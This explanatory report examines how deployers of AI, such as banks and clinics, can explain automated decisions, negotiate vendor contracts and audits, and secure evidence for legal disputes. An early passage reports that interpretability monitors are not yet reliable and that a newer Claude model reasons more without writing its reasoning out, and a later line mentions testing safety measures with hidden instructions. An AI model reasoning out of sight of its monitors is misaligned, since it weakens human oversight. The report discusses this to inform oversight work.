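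Even in a simple example, it is difficult to show what caused an output. The poem's first line ended with "grab it", and the activations suggested that Opus 4.6 had planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and used the difference to adjust the model. With a strong enough adjustment, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, which is good evidence that the planned rhyme influenced the output. But the adjustment worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The test involved one word in a two-line poem, and the researchers had complete access to the model. A refusal based on 20 pages of bank statements would be far harder to trace, and the bank could not alter the vendor's model to test the explanation.

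Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on this kind of full understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank should therefore be sceptical of any vendor that presents a similar monitor as sufficient on its own.

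Lindsey also explained that the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

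Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that models are hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most of the neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, accounts of mechanisms may become practical sooner than Anthropic's change of direction suggests. But knowing what most neurons respond to is still some way from knowing why thousands of them together led to one refusal.

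### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

The law requires less than a full account of the mechanism. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to such an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency argued that its logic was a trade secret.

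In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a credit agency had actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court did not think a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand either. It suggested that the agency might satisfy the duty by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

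A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot refuse outright. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Under the ruling, national law also cannot have a general rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The credit agency, rather than the phone company, had to answer because it was the controller of the data it used for the assessment. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court had held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the agency's client "draws strongly" on the score. If a vendor only processes applications on the bank's instructions, the bank has to provide the explanation, so it must be able to get the necessary information from the vendor.

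### Article 86 and decisions with a human reviewer

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on the tool's output, and it entitles people to an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and checks on individuals' creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

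The bank might explain that its tool recommended refusal, that an employee reviewed the recommendation and agreed, and that the main reasons were the applicant's existing debts and irregular income. This explanation doesn't describe the inside of the model, but the bank does need to know that debts and income really were the main reasons.

Under the original Act, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including the provisions that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear whether an applicant could use the right during the delay.

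### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either give an unsuccessful applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for those reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

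The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of any circular before relying on it. The duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation, so a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying that its vendor's model is opaque, even if the circulars no longer apply.

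### Can a deployer explain a decision from the outside?

In principle, the bank can meet all three sets of rules without seeing inside the model, because none of them requires it to explain how the model works internally. The bank can edit the application and run it again to find out how different data would have changed the result.

Giving accurate reasons is harder. A traditional credit scorecard has a fixed list of factors, so the lender can see which ones lowered the applicant's score most, but a language model that reads a whole application has no such list. Suppose the bank takes its reasons from the model's written reasoning and tells an applicant that their debts were too high. If the same application would have succeeded with a more formal covering letter, the notice may have left out a principal reason. Editing the debts, the income and the letter one at a time would reveal this,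 but someone would have to think of testing the letter.

The bank can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts such as income, debts and length of employment, and letting an ordinary scorecard make the recommendation. The reasons then come directly from the scorecard. The model can still copy a figure wrongly, but an employee can check it against the payslip. If this simpler design would work about as well, a bank that lets the model make the whole judgement will find it harder to show that it took reasonable steps.

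### A claim to rely on and a claim to question

A vendor could give the bank a claim like this:

> In October 2026 we ran version 4.2 of the tool on 2,000 of your past applications. We then reran each application, changing one of 15 listed details at a time. Changing the stated income by 20% reversed 310 decisions. Changing the tone of the covering letter reversed nine, five in one direction and four in the other. We did not test details outside the list. You can have every pair of applications so that you can repeat the test, and we will tell you before we change the version.

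The bank could rely on this once it had repeated a sample of the pairs. The vendor has identified the version and the applications, stated results that a second run could contradict, and admitted what it did not test. The bank could use the figures to decide which details to vary when an applicant asks for an explanation.

It should not rely on this one:

> Our interpretability technology reveals exactly why the model made each decision and confirms that it never takes religion, race or gender into account.

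No published method can support that claim for a large language model. To show "exactly why", the vendor would need the account of the mechanism that Anthropic's researchers have found so difficult to produce. A reading that does not mention religion cannot show that religion had no effect. The bank cannot test the claim as written, so it should ask the vendor what result would have shown the claim to be false, and whether anyone has looked for it. If the vendor replies with paired applications and numbers, the bank can use those instead of the claim.

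## Contract terms, audit rights and outside audits

A bank can ask its vendor for paired applications and test results, but the vendor must supply them only if the contract or the law requires it. The contract also limits how much the vendor will pay if the tool causes a loss. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats contracts as the starting point for most AI disputes, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The firm adds that a foundation model developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular use and make the customer responsible for testing. A rejected loan applicant has not signed the bank's contract with the vendor, so its terms do not reduce what the bank owes the applicant.

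### What three vendors promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to Amazon's models and other companies', publish standard terms for business customers. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the services agreement OpenAI issued in May 2025, and the customer agreement AWS (2026) last updated in June.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
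| Accuracy | No warranty | No warranty, but the service must match its documentation | No warranty |
| Cap on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Fees from the previous 12 months for the service at fault |
| Claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those about its inputs or forbidden uses | Those about its inputs, the outputs, its own applications or forbidden uses | Those about any use of the service |
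| Notice of changes | None in the main terms | If an update materially reduces what the service can do | 12 months before withdrawing a material feature |
| Audit rights | None in the main terms | Yearly security report; limited checks on data handling | None in the main terms |
| Publishing test results | No specific rule | No specific rule | Allowed if others can repeat the test |

OpenAI has since replaced its 2025 agreement with one that took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The main clauses seem to have survived, as ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) shows the same rules on notice and indirect losses in August.

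OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, which is the closest any of the three comes to a warranty of quality. How much this protects the customer depends on what the documentation contains. The customer has a claim if OpenAI has written that a feature transcribes 50 languages and the feature handles only 40, but a wrong drug name in a transcript is not a breach if OpenAI has warned in the documentation that transcripts may contain mistakes.

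Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, including deciding where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users to check factual statements. If a clinic accepted these terms and then filed AI-written notes unread, a patient's lawyer could point out that it had skipped a precaution it had agreed to consider.

The cap matters most after a serious injury. If the hospital trust in the earlier example pays £60,000 a year for its diagnostic tool and the contract has a cap like these, it may recover only £60,000 of the £280,000 it could otherwise recover from the tool's developer. The application developer's own contract with the company that supplies the model may have a similar cap.

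Vendors' indemnities, or promises to cover outsiders' claims, protect customers against copyright and similar claims but not against claims over a missed tumour. Customers' indemnities to vendors are broader. A company that builds a letter-summarising tool on OpenAI's model agrees to cover OpenAI if a tenant sues OpenAI over the tool. AWS also charges customers, at its own hourly rates, for the time its employees spend answering subpoenas connected with claims about the customer's use. A hospital sued by a patient could therefore have to pay AWS to retrieve evidence for the patient's lawyers.

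None of the notice clauses covers a loss of accuracy, the change a careful deployer most needs to know about. An update that makes a tool's summaries less accurate does not withdraw a feature, and the vendor may not think it materially reduces what the service can do. If OpenAI sends a notice, the customer has five business days to decide whether to end the contract.

A company that connects directly to a model can record each input, output, model version and date itself, but one that buys a finished product depends on the application developer for those records. The buyer also needs to export them before its contract ends, because OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of that date.

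OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* gives customers the right to audit how OpenAI handles their personal data, at most once a year and at their own expense. Where the law allows, OpenAI may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. Anthropic offers security certificates and audit reports through an online compliance centre. A hospital should read these because a leak of patient records would be serious, but an audit of passwords and access controls does not measure how often the model invents a diagnosis.

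AWS requires anyone who publishes a comparison of its services to include enough detail for others to repeat it, which makes published tests more useful to other buyers. In return, AWS may test the customer's own products and publish the results. The other two companies have no specific rule, but OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures. A bank that wants to test those measures with hidden instructions should get OpenAI's written permission first.

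Answers to a due-diligence questionnaire may not count as contractual promises. The AWS agreement overrides earlier statements and excludes any extra terms in AWS's responses to questionnaires or requests for proposals. A bank that is relying on an answer about accuracy needs to have it written into the signed contract.

### What a large buyer can change

OpenAI has a separate agreement for the US government. The version that the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026 drops the arbitration requirement and the customer's promise to cover claims against OpenAI. It also removes the liability cap for death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Agencies get a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for.

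Several of these changes were made because the law limits what federal agencies can sign, so they are weak evidence of bargaining power. OpenAI kept the disclaimer of accuracy and the 12-month cap for most other losses. A GP practice is unlikely to get a warranty that the standard federal agreement lacks.

A large customer can still negotiate terms for its own purchase. In the federal agreement, the order form overrides the general terms if they conflict, but conditions printed on the customer's purchase order have no effect. A bank spending millions could use the order form to require a maximum error rate on its own payslips, 60 days' notice of a new version and continued access to the old one while the bank repeats its tests. Pinsent Masons lists other protections that financial companies may seek when their suppliers use AI, including approval rights, audit rights, prompt notice of incidents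 and commitments on explainability.

Farrer & Co expects products built for one customer to come with negotiated performance levels and liability terms, unlike off-the-shelf ones. It also advises buyers to consider whether the vendor could pay a claim, for example through insurance. A start-up's unlimited indemnity may be worth less than a large company's capped one.

Whittaker, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute's report *Risky Business*, distinguishes what the law permits from how these negotiations work in practice. The trade body techUK heard about the practice from vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers at a workshop in March 2026. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) concludes that vendors disclose too little and that buyers lack the leverage or technical knowledge to demand more. Buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement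 staff cannot interpret them. Vendors also switch on AI inside products that customers have already bought, sometimes without telling them. A workshop cannot show how common these problems are, but failing to tell customers is particularly serious for a reasonable-steps defence, because a deployer cannot test AI it doesn't know it is using.

Pinsent Masons notes that courts intervene only in limited instances when unequal bargaining power has produced unreasonable contract terms. A British clinic that wanted to challenge Anthropic's cap would normally have to go to arbitration in Dublin, under Irish law.

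A small buyer has more influence over an application developer than over the company that made the model, since the developer may have only a few hundred customers. Some useful promises are also easy for the developer to keep, such as naming the model it uses, sending an email before changing it and storing the logs for two years.

### Where the law requires better terms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, lists terms that banks' and insurers' contracts for digital services must contain, so these firms don't have to rely on bargaining power alone. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, which would often include lending decisions, Article 30 also requires the contract to give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the vendor. The vendor must cooperate, report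 developments that could seriously affect the service and help the firm to leave in an orderly way. If a vendor refuses these terms, the firm cannot lawfully use it for that function.

The "unrestricted" audit right has limits in practice. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the vendor can agree on another form of assurance. Several banks can share one audit. A bank can also use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but it must not rely only on those over time. EU rules extend the inspection rights down the subcontracting chain, which matters when a bank buys a credit tool that runs on another company's model.

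DORA is mainly about keeping services secure and running. It requires the contract to set precise performance targets. A bank could include a limit on wrong refusals among them, but the Act doesn't specify one. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with financial law, whatever the vendor has promised.

Public bodies in the EU can use model clauses for buying AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems covers technical documentation, logs, human oversight, help with explaining decisions and a right to audit the supplier, and there is a lighter version for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, and they leave liability and payment to the main contract. A town council that copies them into its tender saves a lot of drafting and asks every bidder for the same things, but a vendor can still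 decline to bid.

Australia also has model clauses. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes how the country's Digital Transformation Agency built its guidance into the online marketplace where officials buy technology. Officials therefore see the advice while choosing a product, which should help the many agencies that lack the expertise to vet a vendor's claims.

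In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires federal agencies' contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also encourages agencies to ask for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. A second memo, from December 2025, requires agencies buying language models to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. For some purchases, agencies should ask for more, such as test results. The memo discourages them from demanding highly sensitive details like a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

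The December memo implements a presidential order on political neutrality in AI and was not written to help hospitals defend negligence claims. But once a vendor has written these documents for the government, it can send them to other customers with very little extra work, so claiming to have nothing similar becomes a poor excuse for not providing them.

### What an auditor can establish

The usefulness of a right to audit depends on the access that comes with it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a model's outputs miss too much. They distinguished this from access to the model's internals and access to the company's documents and staff.

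An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can measure the credit tool's error rate and see which changes to an application reverse its decision. The bank could do most of this itself, but an outside auditor brings expertise and has no stake in the purchase. Neither the bank nor the auditor could easily find very rare failures or tell whether the vendor had trained the model on the test questions.

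With access to the model's weights and internal activity, the auditor can search for failures more efficiently. Software can use them to calculate which small change to an application is most likely to reverse the decision. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether a dangerous ability is absent or hidden, and alter the internal activity to check a vendor's interpretability claim. Even with this access, the auditor could not fully explain why a particular application was refused.

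An auditor can use documents and interviews to learn how the company behaved. They can reveal that a developer kept restarting a test until it passed, which access to the model could not show. The auditor can also find out which risks staff raised and what managers did about them. But a vendor with careful records may still have an inaccurate product, so somebody needs to test the product as well.

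A description of a system can leave out choices that affect its results. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) recounts how experts examined the source code of FST, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. They found that it discarded some of the less informative parts of the DNA, which nobody could have discovered from the published method or documentation. Later work showed that discarding them overstated the likelihood of guilt. The experts had the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure.

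For an ordinary business tool, auditing both outputs and documents is usually the best value. The auditor can measure the error rate and then check how the vendor obtained its own figure. Access to the model's internals is worth the extra trouble when a very rare failure could be catastrophic, or when the customer relies on a claim about what happens inside the model.

### A review of another company's model

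Deloitte's *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes a review that relied mainly on documents and staff. A financial company was considering a partnership with a supplier whose machine-learning model would help develop products for the company's customers. The company's risk committee wanted an outside opinion before approving the plan. Deloitte examined where the supplier's data came from, how the supplier had built the model, and how it ran the model and produced the outputs.

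The supplier cooperated fully, giving Deloitte all its documentation and assigning someone to explain its processes. But it had not documented those processes well and did not understand what an auditor would need. A right of access could not have solved this, because the records did not exist. A buyer that expects to audit a vendor in its second year should therefore specify in the contract what the vendor must record from the first day.

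The review helped the committee make a better-informed decision, and a record of commissioning it would help show that the committee took care. But Deloitte used its own procedures and did not give a formal assurance opinion, which would have committed it to a conclusion that others could rely on. The case study also reports no error rate. If the model later treated some customers badly, the company would need other evidence that it had tested for that.

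### Assurance levels and certificates

An audit can be called "independent" whether it took two weeks or a year. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale to show such differences. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with fairly restricted access, similar to the best outside testing today. At level 2, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company's practices as well as its models. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for governments to rely on in an international treaty. The higher levels need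 methods that nobody has fully developed yet.

The scale measures how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the model is, so a company could undergo a level 2 audit and get a bad report. What the audit covers also matters to a deployer. An auditor may do important work by confirming that a developer protects its model from theft and tests whether it will help with cyberattacks, but the housing association still won't know whether the model understands letters about boilers. Such an audit could give the association better evidence that the developer's published test results are honest.

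Certificates are easier to find. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires a company to have policies, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way of correcting problems. An outside certification body checks that the company has these in place and follows them, usually with a shorter visit each year and a full reassessment after three years.

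The certificate covers the vendor's management system, not whether a model is accurate, fair or suitable for a hospital, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. A vendor whose AI scribe invents a drug in 2% of notes can hold the certificate if it has identified the risk, decided how to treat it and followed its own procedures. The certificate is still useful, because a vendor with a working process for handling complaints is more likely to fix the scribe.

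A buyer should check which products the certificate covers. AWS's first certificate, in 2024, covered four named services. The buyer can also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others. techUK reports some momentum towards certifying products as well as organisations, which would be closer to what most deployers want to know.

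### Secrecy, security and independence

Vendors reasonably object that a competitor could use what an auditor learns from their records. Most proposed remedies let the auditor reach a conclusion without disclosing the vendor's secrets. The auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, read documents on the vendor's premises and report only the findings. Cen and colleagues add that one kind of access can often replace another. A vendor that will not release its training data could provide a representative sample or let the auditor search the data, and one that will not release its code could offer design documents, internal test results and supervised testing.

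Security is a stronger objection when the auditor wants a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The usual proposal is to keep the weights on the vendor's computers and let the auditor run tests through a controlled connection. This protects the model but leaves the auditor dependent on the vendor's equipment. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* searched the training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. According to Cen and colleagues, the newspaper's lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on the work when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the newspaper had used the machine. An auditor who relies on a vendor's equipment should have the right to keep a separate copy of its methods and results.

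Customers object that the vendor often chooses and pays the auditor. Courts have disagreed about how much this matters. Defendants in two American criminal cases asked to examine TrueAllele, another DNA program. A California court refused in 2015, partly because experts had already published studies validating the program. A New Jersey court allowed access in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement.

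A group of customers could pay for the audit jointly, or a regulator could choose the auditor. If the vendor pays, the report should disclose the fee, who set the scope and whether the vendor could ask for changes before publication. A buyer can give less weight to a report that covers only what the vendor wanted examined. Researchers who test a model without the vendor's invitation are more independent, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends legal safe harbors for outside evaluators, as well as protection for whistleblowers.

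### What may be missing once a dispute starts

A deployer that did not secure a right to evidence in its contract may find that evidence very hard to get later. Cen and colleagues studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that many ended before trial because one side could not obtain the facts. They describe a catch-22 in which a judge will not order access until the claimant shows why it is needed, and the claimant cannot show that without access. They also surveyed 24 proceedings in which someone sought TrueAllele's source code, and the courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

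The paper lists seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents lack. It is mostly about people who challenge an AI system, but a deployer may lack the same things when it has to defend a decision or claim money back from its vendor. The last column of the table lists what the deployer could arrange in advance.

| What is missing | Why it matters in a dispute | What a deployer could arrange |
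|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor may have retired the version that made the decision | Access to old versions for an agreed period |
| Data | Only the vendor can check what the model learned from | A promise to search the data when asked |
| Documentation | It records design choices and known failures | Copies of test reports and lists of known faults |
| Logs | They show what the tool did in the real case | Its own copies of inputs, outputs and version numbers |
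| Expertise | Without it, nobody can frame requests or challenge technical claims | Help from the vendor's engineers, and an outside expert |
| Compute | Repeating thousands of runs takes expensive computing power | A set amount of free or discounted test use |
| Infrastructure | The vendor has the software for running and analysing tests | A test environment like the live one |

Logs cost the least to secure, but they are also the easiest to lose. Canada's immigration department used a tool called Chinook to display applicants' details to the officers who decided on visas. When a refused applicant went to court, the spreadsheets that could have shown what the officer saw were gone, because the department deleted them daily. The court accepted that the tool only organised information and that the officer had decided freely. The department won, but a private company could not count on the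 same result in a country where it must prove that it took care.

Getting evidence from the vendor is especially hard for a deployer, such as a hospital, if the claimant sues only the deployer. The vendor is then not a party to the case, and American courts give non-parties more protection against orders to produce evidence. The hospital may need the vendor's test records to show that its choice of product was reasonable, but the vendor has good reason to avoid attracting a claim. In the EU, a patient suing a manufacturer can ask for a disclosure order, but the hospital may have only its contract to rely on. The contract should therefore require the vendor to preserve relevant records and help with legal claims, at an agreed price.

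Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges who have to decide how much access to order. The judge would first ask whether the claimant needs more access and could prove the claim with it. The judge would then compare the requested access with a baseline, the least access needed to reproduce the facts behind the claim:

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

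The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is the vendor's possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a job applicant might allege that a hiring tool ranks older people lower. The baseline might be submitting test CVs and seeing the employer's instructions to the tool. If that access is worth £40,000 and exposes the vendor to an expected loss of £8,000, the ratio of benefit to risk is 5. Access to the vendor's internal test reports, worth £30,000 at a risk of £5,000, passes because its ratio of 6 is higher than the baseline's.

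Finally, the vendor can offer a less sensitive alternative that would serve the applicant's purpose equally well, or keep the material secret and let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from that.

The definition of benefit is a weakness. A model's weights might cost £20 million to reproduce, so they could pass the comparison whenever a leak seemed unlikely, even though the applicant would learn little more from them than from the test CVs. The vendor's right to offer an alternative should prevent most such results, but judges would still have to quantify risks that neither side can measure well. The test remains a proposal, so a deployer cannot assume a judge will apply it.

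How a deployer describes its tool can also affect what evidence matters. In a case against UnitedHealth, families allege that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly patients. UnitedHealth replied that physicians made the decisions and the tool only guided them. But its policies had promised patients that physicians would decide, and a federal court allowed a claim for breach of that promise to continue. An insurer that plans to rely on human review as a defence therefore needs records of that review, such as how long each physician spent on a case and how often they overruled the tool.

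## When liability rewards disclosure and when it rewards ignorance

A contract can require a vendor to share its test results, but that doesn't help if the vendor never ran the tests. Making deployers liable might give vendors a reason to run them. Deployers who fear lawsuits would want evidence for their defence and would pay for it or switch vendors to get it. Vendors would then produce the evidence and let others check it, though any of these steps could fail.

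### From a lawsuit to a published test

For liability to reward disclosure, the deployer must expect to pay for harm. A clinic has little to fear if patients never learn that an AI scribe caused a mistake, if suing costs more than they could win, or if insurers charge careful and careless clinics the same premium. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. The disclosures covered fewer than half of the incidents involving discrimination or privacy, and almost none of the harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The study suggests that companies are more likely to disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. This fits the theory, although a warning to investors is very different from a test result.

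Checkable evidence must also improve the deployer's chances in court, and the deployer has to know this when it chooses a product. A clinic that learns the value of a test report only after a patient sues has already bought the product, so it can no longer make the report a condition of purchase.

The vendor then needs to gain from supplying the evidence, so its customers must be willing to pay more for it or able to switch to a rival. Switching is hard if no rival supplies the evidence either, or if the customers would have to retrain all their doctors.

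Even a vendor that produces good evidence may show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. That can be enough for a clinic's defence, but patients, researchers and other buyers cannot check the evidence.

### What the evidence is worth

Suppose a vendor sells an AI scribe to 500 American clinics. Each clinic has a 5% chance of facing a $2 million claim, so its expected liability without any defence is $100,000. With only the vendor's assurances, it has a 20% chance of defending itself successfully, which leaves an expected loss of $80,000. An independent test that the clinic's own expert can repeat raises that chance to 60% and cuts the expected loss to $40,000. The value of the evidence to the clinic's defence is therefore:

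expected liability × (chance of success with the evidence − chance without it)

= $100,000 × (0.6 − 0.2) = $40,000

Across 500 clinics, that comes to $20 million. The test may also reveal faults in time to prevent injuries, which would make it worth more.

The result depends heavily on what courts accept.

| What the court accepts | Chance of success without checkable evidence | Chance with it | Value to each clinic's defence |
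|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly evidence that others can check | 20% | 60% | $40,000 |
| A bare assurance from the vendor | 60% | 60% | $0 |
| No defence, however careful the clinic was | 0% | 0% | $0 |

If a clinic can win with a letter stating that the vendor "rigorously tested" the scribe, it has no reason to pay for the test itself. A court that accepts such a letter therefore protects deployers but removes the reward for vendors that produce better evidence. A hospital's non-delegable duty to its patients can also remove that reward, although the hospital might still pay for evidence that helps it prevent injuries or recover money from the vendor.

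The vendor has to weigh the $20 million against its own costs. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and has a 25% chance of finding a fault that, once published, would cost the vendor $30 million in profit from lost sales. A bad result would not help the clinics' defence, so their expected benefit is 75% of $20 million, or $15 million. The vendor's expected cost is $2 million for the audit plus $7.5 million in expected lost profit, or $9.5 million. The audit is therefore worthwhile for the vendor and the clinics together. But if the vendor can charge the clinics for only half of what they gain, its expected revenue is $7.5 million and it will not commission the audit.

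*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of shortfall. It models a company that provides a foundation model to several competing businesses, which add their own safety work and bear all the costs of accidents. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. It gains from a safer model only through these fees, and with subscription fees it receives a share of each business's gain equal to its bargaining power. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's profits. The businesses would be willing to pay for more safety as a group, but they negotiate separately. Tsoy modelled spending on safety and excluded catastrophic risks, so applying the result to evidence is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a single audit also benefits many customers.

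The clinics could solve the problem by acting together. If each committed $20,000 in advance, whatever the audit found, the $10 million would cover the vendor's expected costs, and each clinic would expect a benefit of $30,000. But if the vendor plans to publish the results, every clinic would prefer to let the others pay. The vendor can prevent this by showing the report only to clinics that contributed. That makes the audit easier to fund but keeps the report from the public.

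### Why silence should count as bad news

In one well-known economic theory, vendors disclose their results even if nobody pays them to, because buyers treat silence as a sign of bad results. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie. If the label promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box is empty if the seller says nothing.

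The proof starts with pᵢ, the price buyers would pay if they knew the product had quality i. A seller with that quality can always prove it and receive pᵢ, so it will never accept less. If good and bad sellers used the same vague label, buyers would pay a price between those for good and bad quality, and the good seller would do better by revealing its quality. The best seller that has not disclosed therefore does so, which lowers what buyers expect from the rest, and then the next best does the same until only the worst is left. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman showed that the argument works even for a monopoly, because buyers can compare what the seller disclosed with what it could have disclosed.

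Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but not falsify it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything relevant. By this reasoning, a clinic should assume that a vendor with no published error rate has a very high one. Yet the leading AI developers do not disclose most of the information the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers, and they still have many customers.

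### Why buyers misread the silence

Unravelling requires the seller to know how good its product is, and buyers to know that it knows. Milgrom acknowledged that assuming a buyer can detect when a seller is concealing something is extreme. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies what happens when a company has to pay to learn about its product's risks and buyers can't tell whether it has.

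Suppose 100 vendors sell AI scribes whose rates of serious error are spread evenly between zero and 10%. Of these, 75 have tested their scribes and 25 have not. The 50 tested vendors with error rates below about 6.7% publish their results. The other 25 tested vendors, whose rates average 8.3%, keep quiet, and so do the 25 untested vendors, whose rates average 5%. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so the error rate they should expect from a silent vendor is:

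(share of silent vendors that did not test × 5%) + (share hiding a bad result × 8.3%)

= (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 8.3%) ≈ 6.7%

A vendor that knows its scribe makes serious errors in 9% of notes can therefore sell it as if the rate were 6.7%. Polinsky and Shavell describe such companies as riding "on the coattails" of those that never tested. If all 100 vendors had tested and buyers knew it, a vendor with bad results could no longer pass as one that hadn't tested, and unravelling would start again.

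The untested vendors lose from the arrangement because buyers underestimate the average quality of their scribes. These vendors would like to prove that they have no results to hide. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, since an outside auditor can't establish everything a company knows. A government has a better chance because it can demand documents and make people testify under oath.

Real omissions are just as ambiguous. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers may have left out details because they did not think to include them or because some practical constraint discouraged them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that describing a safeguard in detail could expose its weaknesses to attackers. It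 also expects some developers to withhold stress-test results because they show that safeguards are inadequate. A customer who receives no results cannot tell which reason applies.

Buyers' limited attention also helps vendors hide bad results. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a vendor has 60 test results and a brochure with room for five, a sceptical clinic should assume the other 55 are no better than the worst of those five. The clinic would learn more by choosing the five itself, for example by asking how often the scribe gets drug names wrong.

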